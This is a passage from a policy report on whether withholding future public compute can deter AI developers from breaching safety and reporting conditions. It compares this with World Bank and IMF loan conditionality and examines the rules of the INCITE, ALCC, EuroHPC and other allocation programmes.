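The World Bank seldom withheld loans when borrowers failed to meet its conditions. Its 1992 review found that borrowers had met about half of their conditions, while the Bank released nearly 100% of the loans, according to Berlinschi (2014). Borrowers could also get new loans after breaking earlier conditions. Pakistan received 22 adjustment loans between 1970 and 1997, all on condition that it reduce its budget deficit, but the deficit stayed at 7% of national income.

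These figures allow only a rough estimate of w, because the review counted conditions for one figure and loans for the other. If the Bank withheld 2% of its loans, always from borrowers that had missed their conditions, and these borrowers were half of the total, then it punished 4% of them. If w in the earlier worked example fell from 80% to 4%, the largest breach the provider could deter would fall from $1.94 million to about $97,000.

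Dollar and Svensson (2000), in *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?*, used the World Bank evaluation department's verdicts on loans that ended between 1980 and 1995. The department, which reports to the Bank's board and not to its managers, judged whether a country had really reformed, not whether it had met each condition. By that standard, 36% of the programmes failed, and in Africa about half have historically failed. Almost all adjustment loans were nevertheless paid out in full.

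| | 117 successful programmes | 65 failed programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Democratically elected government | 50% | 32% |
| Average number of government crises during the programme | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Weeks of World Bank staff time on preparation | 141 | 128 |
| Weeks of World Bank staff time on supervision | 69 | 101 |

The last row shows that the Bank responded to trouble by sending more staff. Failed programmes took up nearly 50% more supervision than successful ones, but once Dollar and Svensson allowed for troubled programmes attracting more supervision, they found no sign that the extra effort helped. They attribute success mainly to the borrowing country's domestic politics. Their data cannot show what the same countries would have done without a loan. The evaluators' verdicts are also partly a matter of judgement, although inflation did fall much further after the programmes they rated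 successful.

The evaluators went to a country after the loan had closed, when the Bank had no more instalments to stop. Their findings could have counted towards p only if the Bank had used them to decide on the next loan. A safety institute would have the same problem if it finished its review after the ministry had announced the next round of compute awards.

In *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work*, Svensson (2003) analysed some 200 adjustment programmes and found that the share of the promised money a government received while its reforms were due was unrelated to its willingness to carry them out. Svensson had to estimate this willingness, and errors in the estimate could hide a weak link. Nearly all governments also received nearly all of the money, which left little variation to explain. Lenders may therefore have rewarded reform slightly, but governments would hardly have noticed.

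### Budgets, rescues and friends

Aid agencies usually make funding decisions in two steps. Parliament or the head office first assigns a sum to a country or project, and an official later decides whether to pay it out. *The institutional economics of foreign aid* (Svensson, 2006) explains that by then the money often can't be used for anything else. In that case, an official who refuses to pay can't redirect the money to a better project, and a board or parliamentary committee may cut the next year's budget because the money went unspent.

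Sweden's aid agency, Sida, shows how strong this pressure can be. Many of its country departments made up to 40% of their payments in the last two months of the budget year, and some heads of division then thought up projects of their own to spend the money. Only 2% of the staff interviewed said that promotion depended on how their earlier projects had performed. By the time anybody evaluated a project, most of the people responsible for it had moved to other jobs.

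A compute programme can easily recreate this arrangement. If a ministry reserves 200 chips for one start-up and the start-up breaks a condition, an official who withholds the chips has to explain why they are idle. If there is a queue of approved applicants, the official can give the chips to another applicant the next day and disappoint only the violator. Therefore, w is probably higher in an oversubscribed academic programme than in one built around two or three companies.

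A lender also wants its borrowers to do well. Svensson's *When Is Foreign Aid Policy Credible?* shows that the usual aid contract is not time-consistent, meaning that the donor no longer wants to carry out its threat to cut off aid once a country has failed to reform. The country still has poor people in it, and losing the money hurts them more than the officials who broke their promise. A government that expects to be rescued has less reason to reform, a problem economists call the Samaritan's dilemma.

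The equivalent for a ministry is a national AI project that it has publicized. Refusing compute would hurt the schools and hospitals waiting for the model and embarrass the minister.

Boston University's *Toward More Effective IMF Programs* reports that countries aligned with the IMF's Western shareholders are more likely to receive loans with less stringent conditions from the outset. A borrower with lenient conditions seldom breaks them, so its record looks good and the lender rarely has to decide whether to punish it. The brief was written for the IMF's current review of its loan conditions, the first since 2018. IMF staff say in *2026 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2025) that the review's aims include an evidence-based analysis of how well IMF programmes work and why some succeed.

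An AI company with friends in the cabinet could likewise get a safety test narrowed before signing. A count of breaches and refusals would not show this. Anyone judging whether a programme is strict has to compare the conditions that different developers accepted and what happened to the developers that broke them.

### When withholding did change conduct

The IMF can avoid some of these difficulties by turning a missed condition into a "prior action", a step that the government must take before the IMF's board will consider the next payment. According to the newspaper Dawn, IMF staff listed 11 slippages in their latest reported review of Pakistan. Two serious and repeated ones became prior actions, and Pakistan completed both. One was to publish an assessment of corruption and governance that the country had been arguing about.

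Sri Lanka had to raise electricity and fuel prices back to the cost of supply. It did so, and the board released about $695 million on 28 May 2026, Hiru News reported. Most of the 22 structural reforms due by February had been completed, either on time or late.

A lender needs much less resolve to require a prior action than to refuse permanently. The IMF only has to wait until the borrower does one thing that everybody can check, without giving up on the country or finding another use for the money. A compute provider could similarly hold the next allocation until the developer delivers the overdue test report or publication. The developer would then know that a breach could gain it only a delay, unless it left the programme.

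The method suits duties that a developer can still perform late. It does nothing about stolen weights or an untested model that millions of people have already downloaded. In those cases the provider can only refuse compute permanently or require better security before the next grant, which protects only the next model.

Two countries that urgently needed money are also weak evidence. They had poor alternatives to the IMF's money, and the IMF chose which steps to insist on. Pakistan's finance ministry said many of its commitments came from reforms already under way. If so, the delayed payment changed less than it seems. The other slippages did not stop the loan, and the government agreed to 11 new conditions at the same time.

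Dollar and Svensson read the older record more sceptically. They think lenders should look for governments that already want to reform and stop using conditions to try to create such governments. A loan agreement can still help a sincere reformer convince domestic investors that a policy will last. But the agreement is a weak signal if a third of programmes fail and lenders pay out regardless.

A provider could select developers on the same principle, but the effect depends on what it selects for. If it prefers universities to companies because universities tend to publish, it may see fewer breaches without deterring any. If it prefers applicants that kept their earlier conditions, every current recipient has a reason to keep its own. Selection then amounts to a threat of refusal, and the provider must be equally willing to turn down a promising applicant that broke its conditions. New developers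 have no record to examine, which is another reason to start them on a small allocation.

Paying only for results might avoid the problem, since a funder that has not yet paid has nothing to take back. The European Commission has tried since the late 1990s to tie its adjustment aid to outcomes. Svensson cites an early review from 2004 that found the Commission was still not using measures of the ultimate objectives, and he saw no great change in practice by 2006. A compute provider could make only part of a grant depend on results, because the developer needs the rest for training. The provider could hold the conditional part in escrow.

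Svensson's own remedy is for the donor to promise a total to a group of countries and divide it later according to how each has performed. Similarly, a ministry that would have promised four start-ups 250,000 GPU hours each could instead reserve a million hours for all four and settle the shares after a review. An official who refused one start-up would then leave no chips idle, because the others would receive its share, and those three would complain if the ministry were lenient with the fourth.

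The comparison also helps the provider judge excuses. Suppose a start-up blames a shortage of testers for its late safety report. If three others delivered theirs on time, the excuse is weak, but if all four were late, the shortage probably was the cause. The provider would accuse fewer innocent developers and miss fewer guilty ones, which widens the gap between p and f.

Svensson considers several objections to the scheme. Recipients would know less about how much they will get, though he replies that sharing a pool can reduce uncertainty when the same shocks hit everyone. Managers in the aid agency would lose discretion and might resist. Recipients could also collude, a problem he leaves to further research. Collusion is more worrying for compute than for aid, because a few start-ups in one city can easily agree not to hurry with their safety reports. A ministry dividing compute hours would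 also need to judge compliance separately from technical merit. If a better model could make up for a missed test, the ministry would reward developers that skipped the test to train for longer.

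## What public computing programmes write into their rules

Public supercomputing centres already withhold compute from users who break their conditions, though most of those conditions concern paperwork. Such rules have to specify what a user loses, for which failure and for how long, who decides, and how the user regains access. They also have to set dates, and a centre can be left with nothing to withhold if a date is badly chosen.

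### Late reports at Argonne

The US Department of Energy runs some of the world's largest public supercomputers, including Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory and Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Two programmes, INCITE and ALCC, allocate most of the computing time on these machines to universities, laboratories and companies. INCITE awards up to 60% of the available hours for each calendar year. ALCC awards about 30% for years running from July to June, and favours work of interest to the department.

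The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility requires each project leader to file quarterly progress reports and a final one. Its *Quarterly and Year-End Reporting* lists the penalties for lateness. When a quarterly report is more than 30 days late, the facility stops the leader and the project's users from submitting jobs. After 90 days, it disables their accounts. It restores access within three business days of receiving the report, and anyone affected can appeal to the director.

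The table applies these delays to the INCITE reports for 2026.

| Report due | Centre stops new jobs from | Centre disables accounts from | Share of the year left when jobs stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | 2 May | 1 July | 67% |
| 1 July | 1 August | 30 September | 42% |
| 1 October | 1 November | 31 December | 17% |

A team that ignores the October deadline is banned from running new jobs. It loses at most two months of that year's computing, and loses nothing if it used up its hours in the summer. The harsher penalty comes on 31 December, when the centre closes the team's accounts until it receives the report. This matters most to a team with another year of computing to come.

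The final report is due after the project's computing hours have been used. For ALCC projects ending in June 2026, the deadline was 15 August. If the report is more than 15 days late, Argonne stops jobs on any new ALCC project with the same leader or co-leaders, or does not set the project up if it isn't yet running. This is a small-scale example of future compute as leverage, because the centre uses the next allocation to obtain a report on the last one.

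The dates make this possible because a leader who wins ALCC awards two years running is two months into the second award when the block begins on 31 August, and so could lose ten months of computing. A leader without a second award loses nothing under this rule. ALCF lists no similar block on new INCITE projects, but it promises to restore access after a late year-end report is submitted, which implies that it suspends INCITE accounts too.

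As with the IMF's prior actions, the block ends once the user does one simple thing. The user also gains very little by not filing the report. Suppose the final report takes a week of work worth $3,000, and the new award is worth $500,000 to the team. Even a 1% chance of losing the award is enough to make the team file. Such a rule could therefore work well for reports but fail to secure a safety test that delays a product by three months.

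### Renewal one year at a time

An INCITE award can last up to three years, but the team receives only the first year's hours outright. INCITE's *Renewal Preparation Instructions for Authors* requires a renewal proposal for the second year and another for the third. Each proposal must set out the team's results, its use of the hours and its plans, and helps determine whether the project continues and how much time it gets. The programme can therefore cut an allocation without ending it, a result similar to the middle outcomes in Cetemen and colleagues' model of a midterm review.

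When an INCITE project seeks renewal, outside scientists judge whether it has met its milestones and whether its aims have changed, and specialists check the technical side. A committee that includes the directors of the two centres then decides whether to renew it (INCITE, 2024). ALCC has moved in the same direction. From the 2026–27 cycle it offers awards of up to three years, but projects must apply for renewal each year to unlock the second and third (Department of Energy, *ALCC FAQ*).

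These allocations are staged, but each review takes place before the current stage ends. INCITE accepted renewal proposals for 2027 between April and 20 July 2026, and it usually decides at the end of October and provides new hours from January. Reviewers therefore judge the first half of the year and a forecast of the rest. The year-end report is due on 1 February, a month after the next allocation begins. A breach in November comes after the decision, so it can affect only a later renewal.

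In a three-year award, the committee makes its last renewal decision in October of the second year. The team then works for 14 months with no further renewal at stake, so the last-allocation problem starts before the final year. During those months the team still owes quarterly reports, and Argonne can still suspend it.

After that, INCITE does not extend projects. The team has to compete again with a new proposal, and historically only the top quarter to a third of these have won awards. Strong competition makes it easier for the programme to refuse a team, but it also gives teams less reason to comply, since a team that has kept every condition will probably lose anyway. In the earlier worked example, cutting the chance that promised compute arrives from 0.9 to 0.3 lowers the largest breach the provider can deter from $1.94 million to about $650,000. Experienced teams probably do better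 than the average applicant, so the fall may be smaller in practice.

A mistaken refusal is hard to undo. INCITE considers appeals over procedural or clerical errors, but it allocates all of its computing time at once, so a team that wins its appeal has to wait until hours become free.

The programme has refused some renewals, often because a project had drifted from its original aims or made too little progress, but it gives no numbers. These refusals resemble venture investors' decisions to stop funding failing companies. They are weak evidence that the programme would turn down a project that produced excellent results but neglected a safety duty.

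### Taking back hours that nobody uses

American centres are more open about taking back unused hours, which they do because projects tend to start slowly and then compete for the machine in the last months. The Department of Energy's *Allocation Reduction Information* sets fixed cuts for ALCC projects in the 2026–27 cycle. ALCF's *Pullback Policy* sets maximum cuts for INCITE projects at Argonne, where staff decide each case after discussing it with the project's leader.

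| Programme | Date of check | Share of award used | Share of unused hours removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE at Argonne | 1 May | Under 10% | Up to 30% |
| | | 10–15% | Up to 15% |
| | 1 September | Under 10% | Up to 75% |
| | | 10–33% | Up to 50% |
| | | 33–50% | Up to 33% |
| ALCC | 1 November | Under 10% | 25% |
| | | 10–25% | 15% |
| | 1 March | Under 25% | 50% |
| | | 25–50% | 25% |

Suppose an ALCC project has used 80,000 of its million node hours by 1 November (a node is one server, usually with several chips). The department removes a quarter of the remaining 920,000, or 230,000. The project's leader gets a reminder two weeks before the cut and can request an exemption up to a week before it.

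The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility has a different rule from the Department of Energy's for the same programme. An ALCC project must use half of its hours in the first seven months or lose any remaining hours above half its allocation. If a project with a million hours has used 300,000 by the end of January and runs nothing in February, it loses 200,000 under Argonne's rule and 175,000 under the department's. The difference is small, but a provider that wants developers to respond to a threat should let them work out how much they would lose.

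Removing idle hours takes little resolve, because the project was not using them and someone else usually wants them. *Allocation Reductions*, from NERSC, the department's computing centre in California, reports that 23.9% of projects had used at least 90% of their initial award by 1 October 2024, and only 39.7% were on pace to use that much by the end of the year. NERSC returns the removed time to the research programme it came from, whose managers can give it to other projects or back to the original one on request.

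A developer can therefore infer almost nothing from a centre's cuts to hundreds of idle projects about w, the chance of refusal after a breach in the deterrence condition. The NERSC figures do weaken one excuse for leniency, that withheld hours would go to waste.

Rules against idleness can also make conditions on conduct harder to enforce. They encourage developers to use their hours early, which leaves the provider less to withhold when a later duty falls due. Compute held in escrow would look idle as well, so a provider that kept back 250,000 hours until a developer had finished its safety tests would have to exempt those hours from the cuts for unused time or grant them as a separate award.

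A temporary suspension can lead to a permanent loss of hours when both kinds of rule apply. For example, Argonne might stop an INCITE project's jobs on 2 May over a late report, when the project has used 30% of its hours. If the project stays blocked until 1 September, it could lose up to half of its unused hours, or 35% of the whole award. Filing the report then would restore access but not the lost hours. The cut is discretionary, so a sensible official might waive it, but neither rule requires that.

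### Europe's disqualification clause

A 2024 EuroHPC JU call for AI and data-intensive projects offered companies, start-ups and public bodies up to 50,000 node hours for a year on Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy. The project's leader had to file a final report within three months of finishing. Failure to do so "may disqualify future proposal submissions" by any member of the research group.

The clause applies to people as well as organisations. If EuroHPC JU kept track of names, a founder who neglected the report might not escape the clause by applying through a new company. In Malawi, the lender needed fingerprints to keep track of borrowers. The clause can also penalise a junior researcher who had no say in whether the report was submitted. This gives colleagues a reason to press the leader to file, though it may seem unfair.

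The EuroHPC JU call omits much of what Argonne spells out. It does not state how long the disqualification lasts, who imposes it, or whether filing late can end it. The word "may" also allows officials to do nothing. If a developer thinks officials will almost never use the clause, a lifetime ban can deter it less than a suspension of a few weeks that is certain to be imposed.

The award schedule weakens the clause further. Awards from the April 2024 round ran from June 2024 to June 2025, with reports due by September. The call took applications roughly every two months, and winners in a June round could start in August. If the 2025 schedule was similar, a group could have finished one allocation in June and begun the next before its report was overdue. The clause bars later proposals but doesn't provide for stopping an allocation already under way. EuroHPC JU could close this gap by suspending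 the new project, as Argonne does.

EuroHPC JU's current general terms for its AI Factories, which offer computing and support to AI developers, still commit users to submitting a report after each allocation, acknowledging the compute in publications and contributing to events that publicise results. The terms set no penalty for breaching these duties and refer users to the documents of each call. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* lists the same commitments for its other users. The 2024 clause may still appear in individual calls, but a user who read only the general terms would not know about it.

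EuroHPC JU makes allocation decisions more often under its newer calls. Its *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) offers allocations of six months instead of a year, with six application deadlines in 2026 and a final deadline of 31 December 2033. A research group that needs compute steadily could therefore apply more than a dozen times by then, and no early allocation would obviously be its last. This is close to the open-ended relationship in which, according to the theory, even modest advantages should restrain conduct. To use this leverage, EuroHPC JU would have to check old reports before approving new proposals, but it makes award decisions under this call in the order proposals arrive, which rewards speed.

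### One winner, one year

The Frontier AI Grand Challenge gives a single project much more compute for a year. The winning consortium, EUROPA, includes the Milan company Domyn and two institutes of Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. It plans to release a model with about 500 billion parameters in 2027, according to *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026).

The conditions require more than a final report. Cineca lists full alignment with the EU's AI Act and with open science, including publication of the model's weights and architecture. The Digital SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge* adds a commitment to give the wider community access to the results. Publication will be easy to check, but it falls due when the model is finished, and by then Domyn may have used most or all of the year's compute.

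While training continues, EuroHPC JU could threaten to withhold the remaining months of compute. When they launched the contest, neither it nor the Commission mentioned a review partway through or any compute held back until release. They also didn't promise another award on this scale. Once the year ends, EuroHPC JU could only threaten to withhold ordinary allocations or an award from a future contest that may never be held.

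Domyn has less need of either than it did when it applied. In August 2026, two months after the win, the company raised about $1.1 billion, roughly 90% of it debt, to expand its own supercomputer in southern Italy. Stanciuc (2026), in *Milan's Domyn raises over $1bn Europe's largest AI round, mostly in debt*, describes a machine with 80 Nvidia systems and close to 6,000 chips, which Domyn says it built for models above a trillion parameters. Running all year, the chips would supply about 50 million GPU hours, compared with the 8 million that the winners of the EU's 2024 contest shared.

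Using those chips for a successor to EUROPA's model would cost Domyn money, because it has lenders to repay and could otherwise sell the time to customers. Public compute would save it that money, so V exceeds O, but probably by much less than for a start-up that rents its machines. Domyn (2026) quotes its chief executive, Uljan Sharka, as calling the expertise and infrastructure behind the model "even more important" than the model itself. The company will keep that expertise whether or not it meets the conditions.

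EuroHPC JU may have more leverage through the Fraunhofer institutes, research organisations that will probably want time on public supercomputers for many years. If a failure by the consortium put every member's later proposals at risk, as the 2024 clause did for research groups, the institutes would have good reason to press Domyn to publish. Domyn also has some reason of its own to publish. It trained a small model on Leonardo, and it sells to governments, which may hesitate to buy from a company that broke a promise to the Commission.

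Nobody can recall EUROPA's weights once they are public, so EuroHPC JU would have to require any safety tests before release, while it still had compute to withhold. It could, for example, reserve the last three months of the award for refining the model and grant that compute after an outside test. The consortium would then have to finish its main training run in the first nine months.

The EU's earlier contest shows how successive awards can fail to build a lasting relationship. A start-up that kept every promise in that contest, but built no model larger than the required 30 billion parameters, could not enter the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which required 100 billion. A size requirement was reasonable for frontier developers, but if the Commission wants future awards to reward past conduct, it has to let compliant winners qualify for them.

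### What India could withhold from Sarvam

Sarvam also received a large allocation for a short period, with 4,096 chips for six months. Any obligation concerning the finished model would probably have come due after the allocation ended.

IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI programme, subsidises rented chips. A developer that loses the subsidy can try to keep renting the same chips at full price, so it would lose at most roughly the subsidy, unless chips are so scarce that the supplier rents them to someone else.

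ThePrint puts the state's total financial and computing support to Sarvam at less than $30 million, so this loss can be no larger than that. Spread evenly, the support comes to under $5 million a month, which Sarvam could cover with the money it has since raised.

A government that subsidises rented chips could still stage its support at little cost. It doesn't own the machines, so it can avoid being left with idle hardware after a missed milestone if its contract with the supplier lets it cancel or reassign the hours. It could pay the subsidy monthly and withhold the last payments until the developer delivered its model for testing. The developer would need enough cash to pay the full rent while those payments were withheld.

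Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, offers €125 million in a three-stage, 24-month contest for teams with new approaches to frontier AI, and takes no shares in return (SPRIND, 2026). Teams can spend the money on compute from any supplier, so a team eliminated after the first stage loses funding for compute but not access to a particular machine. South Korea allocates the GPUs themselves in stages.

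### From written penalties to actual conduct

The existence of these rules is not evidence that they made any developer behave better. If a centre never blocks anybody, the threat may be working, or the centre may not be checking. Argonne's penalties are at least precise enough to test, because ALCF must know when each report arrived. If the 30-day rule changes conduct, many late reports should arrive shortly before the thirtieth day, with a sharp drop just after it. A steady rate of arrivals across that date would suggest that leaders ignore the penalty or don't know about it.

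The block on new ALCC projects allows a more useful comparison, between project leaders who have won another award and those who applied and failed. Only the winners can lose an award by failing to report, so if the threat works, they should file their final reports on time more often. They might also do so because they are better organised, so the fairest comparison would be between applicants who narrowly won and those who narrowly missed, as in Howell's study of American grants to small firms. That comparison would test this report's central claim on real allocations, though only for a duty that takes almost no effort to fulfil.

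Few of these penalties enforce safety duties. The American rules on reports, renewals and idle time do not require testing a model for dangerous abilities, guarding its weights or disclosing incidents. However, ALCC leaders sign a terms-of-use agreement with each centre that gives them computing time, and the Department of Energy warns that a breach may lead to suspension. A centre could add a safety duty to that agreement without creating a new sanction.

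Europe comes closer by making compliance with the AI Act a condition of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge. But the Act binds developers whether or not they use public compute, so the condition adds a duty only where it goes beyond the law. Users under the 2024 call also promised not to use their results for military purposes. The call attaches no penalty to that promise, and EuroHPC JU would struggle to detect a breach. A company can sell a model to a contractor that sells to an army, and if the weights are public, the army can download them itself.

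A centre could adapt the ALCC block for safety by barring a developer from starting a new project until an outside tester has confirmed the results for its last model. The other terms would need more change. Argonne can restore access within three business days because a late report does little harm once it arrives. A developer that submits test results after releasing a model may already have exposed users to danger, so a centre would need to set the deadline before release and keep some penalty for missing it even after the tests are done.

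## How much AI developers depend on state compute

Suspending a developer's account deters breaches only if the developer would miss the compute. Before making an award, a provider can roughly estimate V − O, the developer's loss from a refusal, using the share of the developer's compute it would supply next year, how far its price is below the market price, and how many months the developer would need to find a replacement.

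### Putting a number on dependence

Suppose a developer wants K GPU hours next year. The provider would supply a share s of them at a price of c per hour, while the market price is k. An hour is worth b to the developer, which is more than k. If the provider refuses, the developer goes without those hours for m months and buys them on the market for the rest of the year. Each hour it buys costs it k − c more than the state's would have. Each hour it goes without costs it b − c, which is b − k more than that. Over the year,

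V − O = sK[(k − c) + (m/12)(b − k)].

SpaceX's lease of chips to Anthropic gives a rough market price for compute. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compares the two companies' stock-market filings. That is about $5.27 per GPU hour. A small customer with a short contract may pay a quite different price.

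In this example, a start-up wants 2 million GPU hours and would get half of them free from the state. The market price is $5 an hour, each hour is worth $8 to the start-up, and finding a replacement takes three months. The table changes one figure at a time. The last column uses the probabilities from the earlier worked example, under which the threat deters breaches worth up to 32.4% of V − O.

| Case | V − O | Largest breach deterred |
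|---|---|---|
| Half of the compute, free, three months to replace | $5.75 million | $1.86 million |
| The provider supplies only 10% | $1.15 million | $0.37 million |
| The provider charges $4.50 an hour | $1.25 million | $0.41 million |
| Replacement takes nine months | $7.25 million | $2.35 million |
| The start-up cannot afford the market price | $8 million | $2.59 million |

If a start-up loses access to free state compute, most of its loss is the market price it must then pay elsewhere. If the state was already charging nearly that price, the start-up mainly loses the time it takes to switch providers. A start-up that could also switch immediately would have almost nothing to lose, and Bulow and Rogoff's result on sovereign debt applies to that case.

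The formula treats every hour as equally useful, which can understate the loss. A start-up that loses half of its chips has to build a smaller model or train for twice as long, and a rival may launch in the meantime.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone holds around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, and about three-quarters of that comes from chips it designed itself. These figures don't list governments separately. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns a significant minority of the total to "Other" owners, which presumably include public supercomputers.

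OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It estimates that five leading laboratories together used computing power equivalent to about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. The world total was equivalent to a little over 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, so these laboratories used roughly two-fifths of it.

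Public machines are far smaller than those of private laboratories. The EU's network of supercomputers for AI gives researchers, start-ups and small companies free access. In *The European Union's AI Factories*, Lemke and Schneider (2025) judge the machines suitable for training medium-sized models but too small to boost commercial AI across the EU. The table converts public offers of compute into the equivalent number of chips running day and night and compares the results with those for private laboratories.

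| Compute | Chips or H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| EU "fast lane" grant: at most 50,000 GPU hours over three months | 23 |
| Largest grant in the 2026 British call, spread over a year | 160 |
| MareNostrum 5, Barcelona (main AI section) | 4,480 |
| JUPITER, Jülich | 24,000 |
| A planned EU "gigafactory" | up to 100,000 |
| SpaceX chips leased to Anthropic under the May 2026 agreements | 325,000 |
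| SpaceXAI, all uses, end of 2025 | 615,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 |

The estimates for the laboratories are uncertain. OpenAI's true figure could be from 1.25 million to 2.19 million, and Google DeepMind may have had more. But the public machines are much smaller under any plausible estimate. JUPITER would have to be about 70 times larger to match OpenAI's compute, and it also serves researchers who simulate climate or materials.

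### Four kinds of recipient

The next table applies the market price of $5.27 to allocations for four recipients. The allocations are illustrative, as are the shares for the university group and the start-up. The large companies' shares are derived from Epoch AI's estimates.

| Recipient | Allocation for a year | Share of its compute | Cost of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| University group with no compute budget | 100,000 free GPU hours | Nearly all | $0.5 million |
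| Start-up with $5 million in the bank | 1 million free GPU hours | Half | $5.3 million |
| Google DeepMind, a laboratory inside a large company | All of JUPITER | 1.5% | $1.1 billion |
| Anthropic, a frontier developer that rents | All of JUPITER | 2% | $1.1 billion |

Refusal would harm the university group most relative to its means. The British call offers compute without money, so a group that relies on it may have no money to rent compute from a cloud company, and its project would then stop until another public programme accepted it. That could happen quickly in the EU, where Lemke and Schneider report that AI factories decide on fast-lane requests within four working days and on larger ones within ten. An eligible group would then lose little from a refusal unless public providers shared their records of past breaches.

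A university group also has little to gain from most breaches. It may file a report late or skimp on security, but it seldom has a product to rush to market and rarely trains frontier models. The threat to withhold compute therefore works best on recipients whose breaches would usually do the least harm.

The start-up is the most promising target. It could not replace a million free compute hours even by spending all its cash, and the $5.3 million it would need is close to the $6 million at stake in the earlier example. It may also be building something that needs a safety test. But a new investor can end its dependence within a week, as Sarvam's funding shows.

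Laboratories inside large companies hardly need state compute. The largest British grant would add about 160 chips to Google DeepMind's 1.6 million. Such a laboratory can still run short, even if its parent owns a quarter of the world's compute, because it may have to compete with the parent's cloud customers for chips. A state allocation would do little to relieve that shortage. South Korea's Naver, which has its own data centres, declined to reapply for state GPUs.

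Frontier developers that rent their chips depend heavily on other organisations, but not on states. A year of JUPITER would still be worth about $1.1 billion to Anthropic. With the same probabilities as before, the threat to withhold it would deter breaches worth up to about $360 million. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so $360 million is less than three days' revenue. Skipping a test to release a model three days earlier would gain Anthropic less than three days' revenue, because its older models would keep selling in the meantime. Even so, releasing a leading model a month early could easily be worth more than $360 million.

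For such companies, a provider would have to offer far more than any public machine now holds, or use something other than compute.

### What changes dependence over time

A shortage of chips can make even a rich developer dependent on a supplier within months. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth in 2026, but its revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). It limited customers' usage and then turned to SpaceX for compute.

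In the formula, a shortage raises the market price k and the number of months m. Anthropic took in about $2.07 for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter. If an extra GPU hour earned as much as the average one, each month without a replacement for JUPITER's 24,000 chips would cost the company about $100 million on top of the price gap. The figure could be higher if customers were waiting, or lower if the extra chips were used for research.

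A shortage also makes it easier for the provider to refuse a violator, because other users want the chips. But their demand makes it harder for the provider to deliver the compute it promised to a compliant developer. The gain in V − O may therefore come with a fall in q, the chance that promised compute arrives.

Power can be as scarce as chips, so a developer that announces a huge data centre may still need its current supplier for a year or two. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst distinguishes capacity that a company has contracted from capacity that has power and permits and is running. To judge how much a developer depends on it, a provider should count only the compute that the developer can use by the date of the next award.

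As the cost of developing models rises, rich developers depend less on state compute and poor ones depend more. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, so a fixed public allocation would cover a shrinking share of such a developer's needs. A start-up that can't raise more money can buy a smaller share of the compute each new model needs, so it relies more on the state. Once the allocation is too small to build anything competitive, the start-up may stop caring about renewal.

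New investors usually reduce a developer's dependence on the state, but the developer can come to depend on the investors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's prospectus, reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. Some of its investors also supply its chips. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Staging funds this way rewards sales, so a developer has more to gain from releasing a model before the tests are finished. Private staging can therefore raise both G and O.

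Moving to another system adds months to m. Anthropic's prospectus describes software that distributes the company's work among Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, which Forlini quotes the company as saying took "years of significant investment to build". The software lowers costs and makes each supplier easier to replace. A start-up that has tuned its code to one public machine has no such protection. A provider could increase its leverage by choosing unusual chips, but this would make its compute less useful to everybody.

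Long contracts and owned data centres further reduce developers' dependence on state compute. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Anthropic has begun to lease data centres that partners will build and manage for it, for $125.2 billion in rent over five years. A developer with several years of compute under contract has little reason to fear being refused state compute in the near term.

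### Chip deliveries to G42 and Humain

A state that supplies no compute can still control future access to it by blocking chip exports. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that governments let a company gather large numbers of advanced chips only if it accepted regulation of its training runs. Countries without a certified system of regulation could not import the chips. Belfield notes that the scheme would lose much of its appeal if AI progress became less dependent on compute.

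American chip exports to the Gulf came close to testing the idea. In October 2025 the US issued its first licences under an AI agreement with the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025). They covered several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American customers such as Oracle to use there. In November the Commerce Department let two local companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

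The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals for G42 and Humain conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Pietsch (2025) reports in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that the department's export-control bureau would monitor compliance. People who knew about the approvals declined to describe the specific security conditions, Hawkins reports in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*.

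A company that needs a licence for its next order has reason to behave well while it waits, so the department hardly needed a rule making later deliveries depend on how the companies treated the first ones, and it did not announce one. The export bureau's position resembled that of a compute provider deciding whether to renew a developer's allocation.

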